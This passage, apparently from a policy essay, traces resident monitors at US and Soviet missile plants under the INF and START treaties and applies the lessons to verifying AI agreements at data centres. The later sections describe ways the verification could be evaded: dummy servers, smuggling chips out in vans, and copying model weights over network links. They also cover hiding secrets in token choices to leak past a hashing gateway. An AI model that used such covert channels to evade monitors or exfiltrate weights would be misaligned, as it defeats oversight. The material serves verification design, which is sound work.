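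In Lifflander's version, Peterson instead asked for the canister to be opened and the Americans looked inside before the Soviets took the railcar out of the building and demanded that it leave. If the official history is right, the Americans used the viewing to respond to a Soviet ultimatum, whereas in Lifflander's version it looks more like a failed attempt at compromise. The official history is probably more reliable on the sequence because it cites an account that Peterson wrote the next day.

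The monitors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. Given what Lajoie had said about the view from the front, they may have seen only the third stage clearly. Seeing a third stage was still good evidence against an ordinary SS-20, but it did not rule out the disguised missile that CargoScan was built to find. Lifflander wrote only that the missile "appeared to be" an SS-25.

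The railcar then left, and two more railcars with missiles left the same day. The monitors inspected these two by hand and objected, but did not scan them, and neither account mentions anyone opening their canisters. So the first missile, which had caused the crisis, was inspected much more closely than the other two.

Those two missiles had been inspected no less thoroughly than most that had left Votkinsk since July 1988. For about twenty months the monitors had measured canisters and looked inside only a few, and Washington had accepted this. The departures on 9 March therefore added very little to the risk that an SS-20 had left undetected. They were serious because the United States now had a working X-ray machine and a right to use it, and the Soviets had said that they would keep sending missiles out unscanned. If Washington had accepted that, it might have lost in practice a right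 that had taken two years to make usable.

### The protest and the settlement

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. Judging by the notes in Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the State Department had commented publicly by 18 March.

The governments agreed to send experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the US defence secretary on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, the defence industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviets. They spent five days going through the machine and its procedures with Peterson, Connell and Tomilov, and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to the official history, the changes still let CargoScan do what the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning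 missiles.

The United States got what it most wanted, an X-ray of each missile. The Soviets had objected to how the Americans planned to run the machine, and the Americans changed their plan. Both governments could reasonably present that as a success. The history does not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge who gave up more.

American officials also did not settle on a name for what had happened. Lifflander wrote that they declared it an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. But the March 1993 *Presidential Report to the Congress* included it among six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, according to David Hafemeister (2005), a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He thought that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

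In the CargoScan case, his judgment seems right about the missiles, since nobody has produced evidence that one of the three was an SS-20. It is less satisfactory about verification, because a country that can suspend an inspection whenever it disputes a procedure could also do so when it has something to hide. According to the report, the refusal lasted ten days. If it had lasted ten months, the lack of evidence of an SS-20 would have been much less reassuring.

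### Why the dispute stayed small

The standoff over a nuclear missile, with armed guards present and senators looking for Soviet cheating, could have gone much worse. The most concrete reason it did not is that the two sides could leave the railcar in the inspection building. While it stood there, neither had to back down, because the Americans kept their evidence and the Soviets had not let anyone X-ray their missile. The eight quiet days support this explanation, and so does the trouble that followed when the plant decided it could no longer wait and the arrangement failed.

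The right to open a canister also helped. It let Peterson get some evidence about the missile without conceding that the Soviets could refuse a scan, and it gave Washington a reason to believe that the dispute was about procedure. It probably made the American reaction milder. But Peterson did not ask to use it until the ninth day, and it did not resolve the dispute or stop the other two railcars from leaving. If the monitors had already used their eight viewings for the year, they could not have opened the canister.

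Lifflander gave some of the credit to the people on site. He wrote that Washington had formally given the team at Votkinsk full authority to make decisions because the first two years had gone well. According to the official history, senior officials in both countries reviewed the problem while the railcar waited, so that authority must have had limits. The men at the plant kept the peace and agreed on the temporary storage, but they failed to settle the Soviet objections in February and again on 9 March, and a delegation from each capital had to resolve them.

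Experience at the site did matter once the delegations arrived. Connell had commanded the American post for much of its first 16 months, and Tomilov had been dealing with the Americans since July 1988. Both knew the machine, the plant and each other. The two governments took only five days to rewrite the procedures for X-raying a nuclear missile. It would probably have taken longer in Geneva, where the negotiators could not go and look at the building.

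Both governments also had a larger treaty to protect, START, which they were negotiating. Baker and Shevardnadze were due to meet in Washington on 4 April. The documents listed in the State Department's *Chapter 4, February–April 1990* show no pause in the START work. One is a memorandum for a START meeting that Baker apparently held on 9 March, the day the railcars left. Another is a paper from Baker's START files on which President George H. W. Bush wrote "go ahead" on 15 March. Shortly before the ministers met, a Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart that Shevardnadze wanted START finished "as quickly as possible", according to a memorandum published by the State Department.

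After the meeting, Baker said there had been progress on several issues, including how to verify mobile missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The SS-25 was a mobile missile, so an open quarrel about X-raying it would have made the talks on verification harder.

This evidence is circumstantial. None of these documents is known to mention CargoScan as an issue the two sides had to resolve for the sake of START. Soviet interest in START also explains the settlement better than the confrontation, since it had not kept the Soviets from sending out the railcars. Perhaps the plant and its ministry, worried about deliveries and secrets, pushed the dispute to a crisis, and the Foreign Ministry then wanted to end it. That would explain why Soviet behaviour changed so quickly after Baker's protest, but no Soviet document is available to confirm it.

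In Washington, Helms and others were using the delay to argue that nobody could verify such a treaty, which made it hard for the administration to ignore a refusal. But on 23 February, a week before the crisis, Bush had told Congress that his policy on Soviet compliance had made progress overall, in a letter published by the George H.W. Bush Library (1990). He was still making that case a year later, when he sent Congress the report that covered the dispute and wrote that American insistence on strict compliance had brought positive results (Bush, 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). A firm protest followed by a quick repair was therefore about the best outcome available to him.

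### Using one plant as an argument at the other

American and Soviet officials discussed reciprocal treatment at Votkinsk from the first weeks, when Englund met Tomilov and Vyacheslav Lopatin, who helped coordinate the inspections for the Soviet side. They also discussed construction schedules and technical data. A Soviet official who wanted something for the monitors in Utah could raise it with the American commander at Votkinsk, whose own team needed housing and permission for outings.

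This worked better for things both teams needed, such as housing, than where their surroundings differed. The Soviets in West Jordan could go to ball games and service clubs several times a week, while the Americans in Votkinsk waited a day to hear whether they could leave a compound half the size of the Soviets'. The United States could have lowered conditions in Utah to match, but it apparently chose not to. That was sensible, because Soviet officers who gave talks to community groups were good publicity for the treaty.

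American leverage almost disappeared in the dispute over CargoScan, the X-ray system at Votkinsk. The Soviet side had already agreed to do without X-rays at Hercules, so when it refused to let the Americans use CargoScan, Washington had no matching right to suspend. Washington could have stopped showing rocket motors to the Soviet monitors, but denying them a treaty right would have ruined its complaint that Moscow had denied it one.

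Reciprocity may have had more influence on what the Americans were willing to ask for. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 1989 hosting Soviet inspectors had made some American officials uncomfortable. One predicted that in the START talks the government would pay more attention to the "Red-on-Blue dimension", meaning the disadvantages of having Soviet inspectors in the United States, such as the cost of protecting secrets. An American negotiator who demanded a more powerful X-ray machine or a longer list of plants had to consider how a Soviet team would use the same rule at an American company.

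### The burden on a state plant and on a private one

Monitoring was more intrusive at Votkinsk than at Hercules, which had to show only the outside of its rocket motors. The Soviet plant had to let foreigners climb into its railcars, open some of its missiles and X-ray the rest, while it was delivering a weapon that the Soviet armed forces were still deploying. Soviet engineers also had to build structures and a railway spur for a foreign machine that they had good reason to distrust. The difference came mainly from what each plant shipped and had little to do with who owned it. A private company that assembled look-alike missiles would have faced the same demands, and an American court might have had to consider them.

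The plant's interests also differed from the government's, even though the state owned it. The fines are the best evidence of this, because one part of the Soviet state charged the factory for a delay that resulted from the right to inspect missiles that another part had promised the Americans. If the $27,000 built up over the whole eight days, the factory was charged about $3,400 a day for a single railcar. That was a small sum for a missile plant, but the managers evidently took it seriously, and their impatience helped to end the pause on 9 March.

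Hercules is not known to have paid for a delay of that kind. If a dispute had kept one of its motors at the portal for eight days, the company could have cited its contract and perhaps made a claim against the US government, whereas the managers at Votkinsk could only appeal to their superiors.

They seem to have done so effectively. The defence industry's representative for the plant led the Soviet delegation that settled the dispute over how monitors would examine missiles, and Tomilov, who had spoken for the plant since 1988, also took part. The Americans then changed their procedures to meet Soviet concerns. Hercules had constitutional rights that no Soviet factory could claim, but it had no known part in negotiating the rules for monitoring at its own gate.

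## Continuous monitoring under the START treaty

On 31 July 1991, after three years with monitors at Magna and Votkinsk, Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). It limited long-range nuclear weapons and again allowed resident monitors, this time at three missile plants. The Americans could monitor Votkinsk and a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine. The Soviets could monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, which belonged to Thiokol, a private contractor like Hercules.

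The break-up of the Soviet Union delayed the treaty's entry into force until 5 December 1994. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited Soviet weapons, and they first had to ratify START and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear arms.

### Counting missiles at the gate

A single SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have violated the INF Treaty, but START let each side keep long-range missiles up to agreed limits. Its monitors were there mainly to count mobile missiles, which travel by road or rail. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, OSIA's director, told reporters that these missiles were "at the heart of the verification regime". Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* explains that mobile missiles are good for stability because they are hard to target, but that they are also hard to count, which is bad for arms control.

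The count relied on serial numbers. An escort told the monitors a missile's type and expected arrival time at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. The monitors measured the canister and read the number on it. The host government also had to report the number to the other side within five days of producing the missile. Inspectors at a missile base could later read the numbers on its mobile missiles and compare them with the list. A missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating, even if the base held the right total.

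The number of mobile missiles a country had should have equalled the number it declared at the start, plus those that had left the plant, minus those it had destroyed or fired. The monitors gave the United States its own count of the missiles that had left the plant, but the starting figure was less reliable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the official American commentary on the rules, Soviet negotiators said they were not certain which first stage was in which existing canister, and they refused to open the canisters to find out. Existing missiles therefore had a number only on the canister, while new ones also had one on the first stage.

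START gave monitors no right to X-ray a declared missile. The host could choose imaging to show that a container held no missile, if it gave six months' notice, according to the official commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency leaves out this exception when it says that START did not allow imaging at all. A monitor who only had to count missiles did not need to know the length of a second stage. After the dispute over CargoScan, both governments may also have been glad to avoid another argument about X-rays.

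### What START would have meant for a company

The fence, the portal, the two extra road exits and the limit of 30 monitors at a plant were much the same as under the INF Treaty. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* also allowed up to four doors for staff, each no more than a metre wide. The host had to block any tunnels under the monitored strip around the fence and warn the monitors before putting up a crane within 20 metres of it. The host paid for the fence, and the inspecting party paid for its utilities, its storehouse and the lighting.

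A Soviet team could have brought much better equipment to Promontory than the striped pole at Magna. The US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists cameras that measured vehicles remotely, infrared sensors, and a cable that would signal a break in the fence. The cameras could record continuously, so a foreign government would have had a film of everything that left the plant. But the two sides had to agree on each camera's field of view, and the monitors had to send their data home unencrypted, so the Americans could have checked it.

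Unlike the INF Treaty, START tied the end of monitoring to each plant's production. Monitoring had to stop within a year of the host's notice that the plant no longer made the missile. The only exception was for plants that stopped production before 31 May 1994, where monitoring could continue until 31 May 1995.

### Why no monitors came to Promontory

Thiokol assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper, also called the MX. Hercules made motors for the same missile, but START counted a Peacekeeper by its first stage. The United States kept its Peacekeepers in silos, yet the treaty treated them as mobile missiles for monitoring. The reason may again have been reciprocity, since without the Peacekeeper the Soviet side would have had no American plant to monitor.

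Russia never used its right to monitor Thiokol. In December 1997 a US government fact sheet, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*, noted that the former Soviet side had never done so. Russia had held the right for more than six years when it lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had ended.

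Neither the fact sheet nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency gives a reason. The most likely one is that there was almost nothing to count. The United States had deployed only 50 Peacekeepers, the last of them in 1988, so any that Thiokol was still building when START took effect would have been for tests or spares. Russia was also short of money in the 1990s and would have had to pay for most of a new post.

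Two Russian articles from December 2009 tell the story differently. *Bulava Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), published in translation by Watching America, complains that the Americans asked Russian inspectors to leave after Peacekeeper production stopped at a plant in Utah. RIA Novosti (2009) reported that the Russians left the Hercules plant in 2001 after the last American intercontinental missiles came off the assembly line. Both articles seem to confuse the two Utah plants. The right to monitor Promontory lapsed because production had ended, but no Russians were stationed there. The Russians at Magna went home a month later because the INF inspections had reached their time limit. The articles appeared as the Americans were leaving Votkinsk, when a story about Russians being sent home from Utah was useful to Moscow.

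### START inspectors at Magna

The official commentary also contradicts the claim on *Russian Inspection Station* that the monitors' buildings at Magna served START. It says the plant "will not be subject to continuous monitoring" under that treaty. The confusion is understandable, because START did allow inspections there. The 1997 fact sheet lists the plant as a missile facility open to inspection and as one of three American "suspect sites", where Russian inspectors could check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages. The other two were Aerojet's plant in Sacramento, California, and Hill Air Force Base in Utah.

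For the company, a suspect-site inspection was in one way more intrusive than portal monitoring, because the inspectors could go inside. From May 1995 they could inspect the entire site up to twice a year. They could look for a hidden missile stage in any building or room large enough to hold one, though an escort could instead satisfy them with measurements or a view from the doorway. For the last six years of INF monitoring, Russian suspect-site inspectors could therefore ask to enter the Magna plant, while the Russian portal monitors had to stay outside the fence. The fact sheet does not record whether any suspect-site inspection took place there.

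The United States could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but it could reject an inspector only if that person was under indictment in the United States or had been convicted or expelled by it. According to the official commentary, monitors were the greater counterintelligence concern because they stayed longer and moved about more freely.

### Pavlograd and Votkinsk

American monitors began work under START at both plants in January 1995. Pavlograd had assembled the SS-24, a long-range missile that could travel by rail. Monitoring there ended on 31 May 1995, the date in the exception for plants that had stopped production early, so Pavlograd had probably stopped assembling SS-24s before the monitors arrived. The negotiators chose that date in 1991, presumably expecting the Americans to have several years at the plant, but the delay in bringing START into force left them about five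 months. The United States sent monitors despite the short period, while Russia left its right to monitor Promontory unused for six years.

The Americans at Votkinsk worked under both treaties until 31 May 2001. After that they could no longer use CargoScan, but they still measured each canister and read its number. The plant was now making the SS-27, or Topol-M, as well as the SS-25. Russia built dozens of missiles during the START years, according to The Washington Times (2009), so the monitors had much more to count than they would have had at Promontory. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) reported that the last 20 Americans left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired.

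| Plant | Treaty | Monitors | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magna | INF | Soviet, then Russian | July 1988 | May 2001 |
| Votkinsk | INF | American | July 1988 | 31 May 2001 |
| Votkinsk | START | American | January 1995 | 4 December 2009 |
| Pavlograd | START | American | January 1995 | 31 May 1995 |
| Promontory | START | None | Never | Right lapsed 27 April 2001 |

### Why New START left it out

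The two countries signed a replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010, which did not provide for resident monitors. Russia had wanted the Americans out of Votkinsk, as Brookings noted during the negotiations, and its complaint about the lack of reciprocity had some merit. For eight and a half years, Americans had been stationed at a Russian missile plant while no Russians were stationed at an American one. The United States was no longer building new long-range missiles, so Russian monitors would have had nothing to inspect.

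Washington had also weakened its own position. In the autumn of 2008, the George W. Bush administration sent Moscow a proposal that did not include monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, the official responsible for verification, told The Washington Times that the proposal limited warheads but not missiles, so the United States would not have needed to count every missile Russia built. She argued that the Obama administration, which did want to limit missiles, could have restored the monitoring at Votkinsk. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) that her suggestion "just floors me". Obama's officials told congressional staff that they "got stuck" with the Bush administration's offer.

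DeSutter was right that an offer nobody had accepted did not bind the next president. But Russian negotiators had already learned from the offer that Washington could do without the monitors. It is less clear how hard the Obama administration tried to keep them. AFP cited reports that the administration had pushed for an extension and Moscow had refused, while The Washington Times reported that it had decided not to seek one. Both could be true if the administration asked early and gave up before October 2009, when the two sides signed the papers for closing the post.

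Most of those who regretted the loss were Senate Republicans. One senior aide told The Washington Times that without Votkinsk "Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles". Another said that "you can't count mobile missiles from space". Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona warned that the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian forces when START ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

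Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, thought the monitors were no longer necessary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes him as saying that the monitors dated from a time when Americans feared large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, which had "proven not to be a genuine worry". It also points out that New START gave a serial number to every long-range missile and bomber, allowed 18 inspections a year, and required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its plant. Both countries had found parts of the old system too costly and intrusive.

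The notice was a weaker check than a monitor at the gate because it covered only the missiles that Russia announced. While the Americans were at Votkinsk, Russia would have needed a second assembly plant to build a missile without their counting it. After they left, it could have built one without announcing it and hoped that the satellites missed it. But the launchers and crews for such missiles would still have been hard to hide. The Republican aides had a good case that the United States would know less about Russian production, but a weaker one that Russia could secretly deploy hundreds of missiles.

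The new checks also depended on Russian cooperation. By January 2023 Russia was refusing American inspections, and the next month it suspended its part in New START, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The treaty has since expired. In February 2026 a State Department official denied that the two countries were still informally keeping to its limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

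### The evidence from a second private plant

By July 1991, American officials knew how three years of monitoring at Hercules had gone, and they agreed to the same monitoring at the plant of a second contractor, Thiokol, with better cameras for the Soviets. They would probably have resisted if the monitoring at Hercules had been a disaster. But they also badly wanted to keep their own monitors at Votkinsk, so their consent is only moderate evidence that they thought the burden on a company was small.

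Thiokol's case adds almost no evidence about how a company copes with resident monitors. The United States had to fence the plant only after Russia gave at least 30 days' notice that it was sending a team. No team ever came, so Thiokol probably never had to send trucks down a new road or train drivers to keep quiet around foreigners. The extra years at Votkinsk are good evidence that monitors can count a weapon in production for a long time, but that plant belonged to the state. Hercules, later Alliant, remains the only private American plant that had foreign monitors at its gate under either treaty.

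## Monitoring the exits of an AI data centre

The nearest thing in the AI industry to the Hercules plant is a data centre, a building full of computers on which a company trains AI models and runs them for customers. Like the plant, a data centre is fenced and often privately owned, and its most important equipment comes and goes by road: AI chips, the specialised processors that do most of the computing. Several researchers have proposed monitoring the movement of these chips, and some cite the missile plants.

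### Proposals that draw on the missile plants

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists dozens of ways for states to check each other's AI work. One is "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", in which AI chips and other materials would enter and leave a data centre only through portals that both sides watch. The paper cites START's rules as the precedent. It rates the method's feasibility as high, with less than two years of preparation, because data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them.

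The INF record supports that estimate. Monitors reached Magna seven months after the treaty was signed, and the detailed rules took about two years.

The entry is meant to prevent chip theft, which here includes a government secretly moving its own chips to a hidden site. A note adds that the two sides might also want to monitor network traffic to reduce the risk of someone improperly moving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but this part of the catalogue does not cover that subject.

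*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) mentions both Votkinsk and the Hercules plant. It examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that in two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. For an AI treaty with many members, it recommends a new international inspectorate instead. The inspectorate would rely mainly on remote monitoring of things such as electricity use and chip exports. It would send people to a site when something looked wrong, and make routine visits to the largest facilities.

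One reason to prefer remote monitoring is the number of people needed on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The teams at Magna and Votkinsk did monitor continuously, with up to 30 people at each plant. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than ten megawatts of capacity, and 30 monitors at each would be 15,000 people. An agreement could reduce that number by moving AI chips into fewer buildings, as they also suggest.

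Another paper that cites the INF Treaty, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), argues that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, while nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system in advance. It describes the SS-20 and SS-25 as missiles that looked identical from the outside but had different warheads, although the American monitors told them apart by their stages. The argument holds for rules about what a model can do. It is less convincing for rules about chips, because INF monitors did not have to measure danger either. They looked for the objects that the treaty banned.

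### A cap on chips at a declared site

Suppose an agreement allows a company to keep at most 100,000 AI chips at one declared site, and the site has 98,000. Trucks then deliver 30 racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers, with 72 chips in each. The site now has 100,160 chips, 160 over the limit. Monitors working under the Hercules rules would miss this, because those rules gave them no right to stop or search incoming vehicles.

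Monitors at Hercules could ignore arrivals because workers made the rocket motors inside the fence, and a motor had to leave the plant to become part of a missile. A data centre receives its chips already made, so a company would break the cap by bringing in too many, and monitors would have to count every chip that arrives.

Monitors would also have to count departures, because a chip that leaves could go to an undeclared site and each departure makes room under the cap for another chip. As in START's missile count, the number of chips on site should equal the number at the start, plus arrivals, minus departures.

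The starting number of chips would be hard to establish from outside the fence. At an existing data centre, inspectors would have to go in at least once to count, which the INF monitors never did at Hercules. At a new one, they could start monitoring before the first chip arrived.

The cap would also need a better unit than the chip. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks can train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. A company could therefore replace 100,000 old chips with 100,000 new ones, stay within the cap and have about four times the training capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting in "H100-equivalents", named after an older NVIDIA chip. Monitors would then have to identify each model of chip and keep a conversion table up to date, whereas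 the INF negotiators had to write down the dimensions of the Pershing II only once.

### Servers in the back of a van

The Hercules size limits, 3.25 metres in length and 1.02 in diameter, would be useless for chips. According to Gigabyte's *DLB2 CB3 datasheet*, a full rack of 72 chips is 2.30 metres high, 1.07 metres deep and 0.60 metres wide. It would fit through the metre-wide staff doors that START allowed, and it could leave in a van that the Soviet monitors would have had to let through unopened.

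Chips can also travel in smaller loads. An eight-chip server from NVIDIA is about 90 centimetres long and weighs 123 kilograms in its lighter version. A van with a one-tonne limit could carry eight of these servers, or 64 chips. A single chip on its circuit board would fit in a backpack.

Monitors would therefore have to open almost every vehicle and perhaps search bags. The burden would be heaviest during construction and upgrades, but the bulk deliveries would be easy to handle. One hundred thousand chips fill about 1,390 racks. If a truck carries ten racks, that is 139 truckloads, or about a third of an ordinary week's traffic at Hercules.

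Monitors at a data centre could miss a few smuggled chips with little harm, whereas a single smuggled SS-20 would have been a serious violation. To exceed a cap of 100,000 chips by one percent, the company would have to bring in 1,000 extra chips, or 16 vanloads at 64 chips each. If the monitors opened one van in ten, chosen at random, they would have an 81 percent chance of opening at least one of them. If the company carried the chips in one at a time, it would need 1,000 trips and would have practically no chance of avoiding every check.

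Random checks would work less well if the agreement set a very low limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. One van could carry several times that number away from a declared site, so monitors would need to check nearly all departures.

### Telling a real chip from a dummy

A monitor who opens a crate also has to recognise what is inside. A tape measure was enough to identify a rocket motor, but AI servers look much like other computers. The simplest check is to read the serial numbers and compare them with a register. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheater.

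*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. To prepare for an inspection, the men allegedly set up dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

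This is a good argument for watching exits continuously. Inspectors who visit occasionally see only what is there that day, while a monitor at the gate could have stopped the real servers on their way out. But a company could also fool gate monitors by sending out 216 dummies, having them recorded as departures, and then bringing in 216 working chips without appearing to exceed the cap.

Monitors can solve this by testing chips as well as looking at them. Many AI chips contain a secret digital key that lets the chip prove its identity when it is switched on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then using this test for confirmation. The portal would then need a test bench with power and cooling, which is much more equipment than the striped pole the Soviets used.

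The monitors could not run the test on broken chips, which would leave the site regularly. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a computing centre with 1,056 controlled chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 450 a year and receive as many replacements. The monitors could examine the broken chips by hand or watch staff destroy them. Either way, they would learn how many chips the company had and which models it was buying and when, all of which competitors would want to know.

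### Why a gate cannot contain a model

An agreement might also require that a powerful model stay at a declared site, but a model can leave over a network link, without a vehicle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries ten gigabits a second can send it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 gigabits a second as typical for a link at the edge of a data centre. At that speed, the transfer takes 80 seconds.

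Monitors could not solve this by searching people either, because a terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Someone who steals missile drawings still needs a factory to build the missile, but someone who receives model weights and has enough suitable chips can start running the model almost immediately.

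### What happens inside the fence

Monitors at the gate would learn even less about what the chips are doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The deliveries, cooling equipment and staff might look the same in both cases.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A site with 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would pass the limit in about seven hours, during which the monitors at the gate might see one change of shift. Sixteen H100s at the same speed would need about five years, which helps explain why the proposal allows such small groups of chips to go unmonitored.

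A banned motor hidden inside the Hercules plant would have had little military use until it left. But a company can use an AI model without moving it out of the data centre, by letting people elsewhere send it questions or by having it do research on the site's computers.

Monitoring the gate would still limit what the site could do, since a company cannot train a model on chips it does not have. If the cap on chips were so low that a prohibited training run would take years, counting them might be enough. But at any site large enough for modern commercial work, the monitors would need to know something about the computing itself.

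### Watching the network

The closest electronic equivalent of the Hercules portal is a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, all data entering or leaving the centre would pass through this gateway. For each batch of data, it would calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, from which it could not reconstruct the data.

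The company would keep the original data, and inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the company to put the data behind them into a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes and came from declared work. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, according to the paper.

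Each side would have to check that the other was not using the gateway to send hidden messages. The company could hide information in the labels on data packets or in the timing between them, so the gateway would rewrite the labels and release packets on a schedule. The inspectors could use their equipment to smuggle out company secrets along with the hashes, so an optical splitter, a glass component that copies the light in a fibre, would give the company a copy of everything the inspectors received.

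This answers an objection like the one the Soviets raised at Votkinsk in 1990, when they worried about Americans storing X-ray images on tape. The host would keep the sensitive record, and the inspecting state would hold fingerprints that are useless without it.

The design still has a large leak. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and often has several reasonable choices for the next one, so a company could choose among them to encode a secret message. Inspectors could re-run the model to check the choices, but small numerical differences between runs would leave room for about a tenth of a bit of hidden information per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a busy site with 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, compared with minutes if there were no gateway. They think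 making the calculations exactly repeatable could nearly close the leak, and some AI developers already do this.

A simpler idea is to limit how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only ten gigabytes go out, nobody can have stolen more than that. But the answers to customers have to leave too. At the speeds that Cankaya and colleagues assume, the same busy site would produce 400 million tokens a second. At about 17 bits each, that is a terabyte of ordinary answers every 20 minutes, and compressing the text to a tenth of its size would extend this to only a little over three hours. A strict limit is therefore practical for a site that mainly trains models, but not for one that serves millions of people. *Haiku to Opus* suggests that the most capable model could answer only yes or no, while a smaller model outside the limit writes the full reply. That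 works on some mathematics and coding problems, but few customers would accept it for everything.

### Cameras, chips and workloads

Other proposals would let the inspecting state put people, or at least instruments, inside the fence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to detect anyone adding, removing or modifying them. UN missile inspectors in Iraq set a precedent by putting remote-controlled cameras at engine test stands. Inspectors would now also have to guard against someone replacing the live picture with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that digitally sign their footage, each placed in view of another.

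Location checks would need less access. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close. A prototype has worked on H100s, and NVIDIA is developing its own version. These checks could expose a chip that had left for another country, but they would give little information about one that had moved across town and none about one that was switched off. Avellar and Grunewald count them among methods that could be ready in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years. The estimates probably differ because Avellar and Grunewald wanted to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart wanted to stop a government willing to spend billions on cheating.

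Inspectors could learn what the chips are computing by having the company log its work and then re-running small parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the results matched, the log would probably be true for those parts. They would also need to check that the log was complete, which they could do by comparing it with power use and the number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes combining such checks with interviews and whistleblower programmes, so that a cheater would have to defeat several independent systems.

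Inspectors might also rule out large training runs without seeing any code. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a finished model to answer questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see and guard the wiring, but the company could keep its models and data private.

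| Addition | Readiness | What the inspecting state would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras aimed at chips | Suitable equipment mostly exists | Layout, wiring and repairs |
| Location checks | About one year against smugglers, two to four against a state | Rough location of each chip |
| Network gateway | Design only, with few demonstrations planned | Hashes, and the results of later checks |
| Power and other sensors | One to three years | How hard the chips are working |
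| Re-running samples of work | One to five years | Whether the samples match the log and obey the rules |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Whatever staff disclose, possibly including secrets |

Scher and Thiergart made the estimates for sensors and re-running in 2024, and progress since then has been mostly theoretical. Cankaya and colleagues write that their gateway still needs practical testing. After a workshop of about 40 people on AI verification, Cankaya described the field in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* as "still tiny" and short of money and skilled people.

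The right-hand column of the table also assumes that the equipment works as intended. Re-running a workload requires loading the company's weights and data into a machine that the inspecting state relies on. A flaw in that machine could expose far more than an inspector at Magna could have seen through the fence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reducing the exposure by having inspectors visit only the largest sites and check only randomly chosen chips or racks there for tampering with the remote monitoring.

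### The gate as a guard for other equipment

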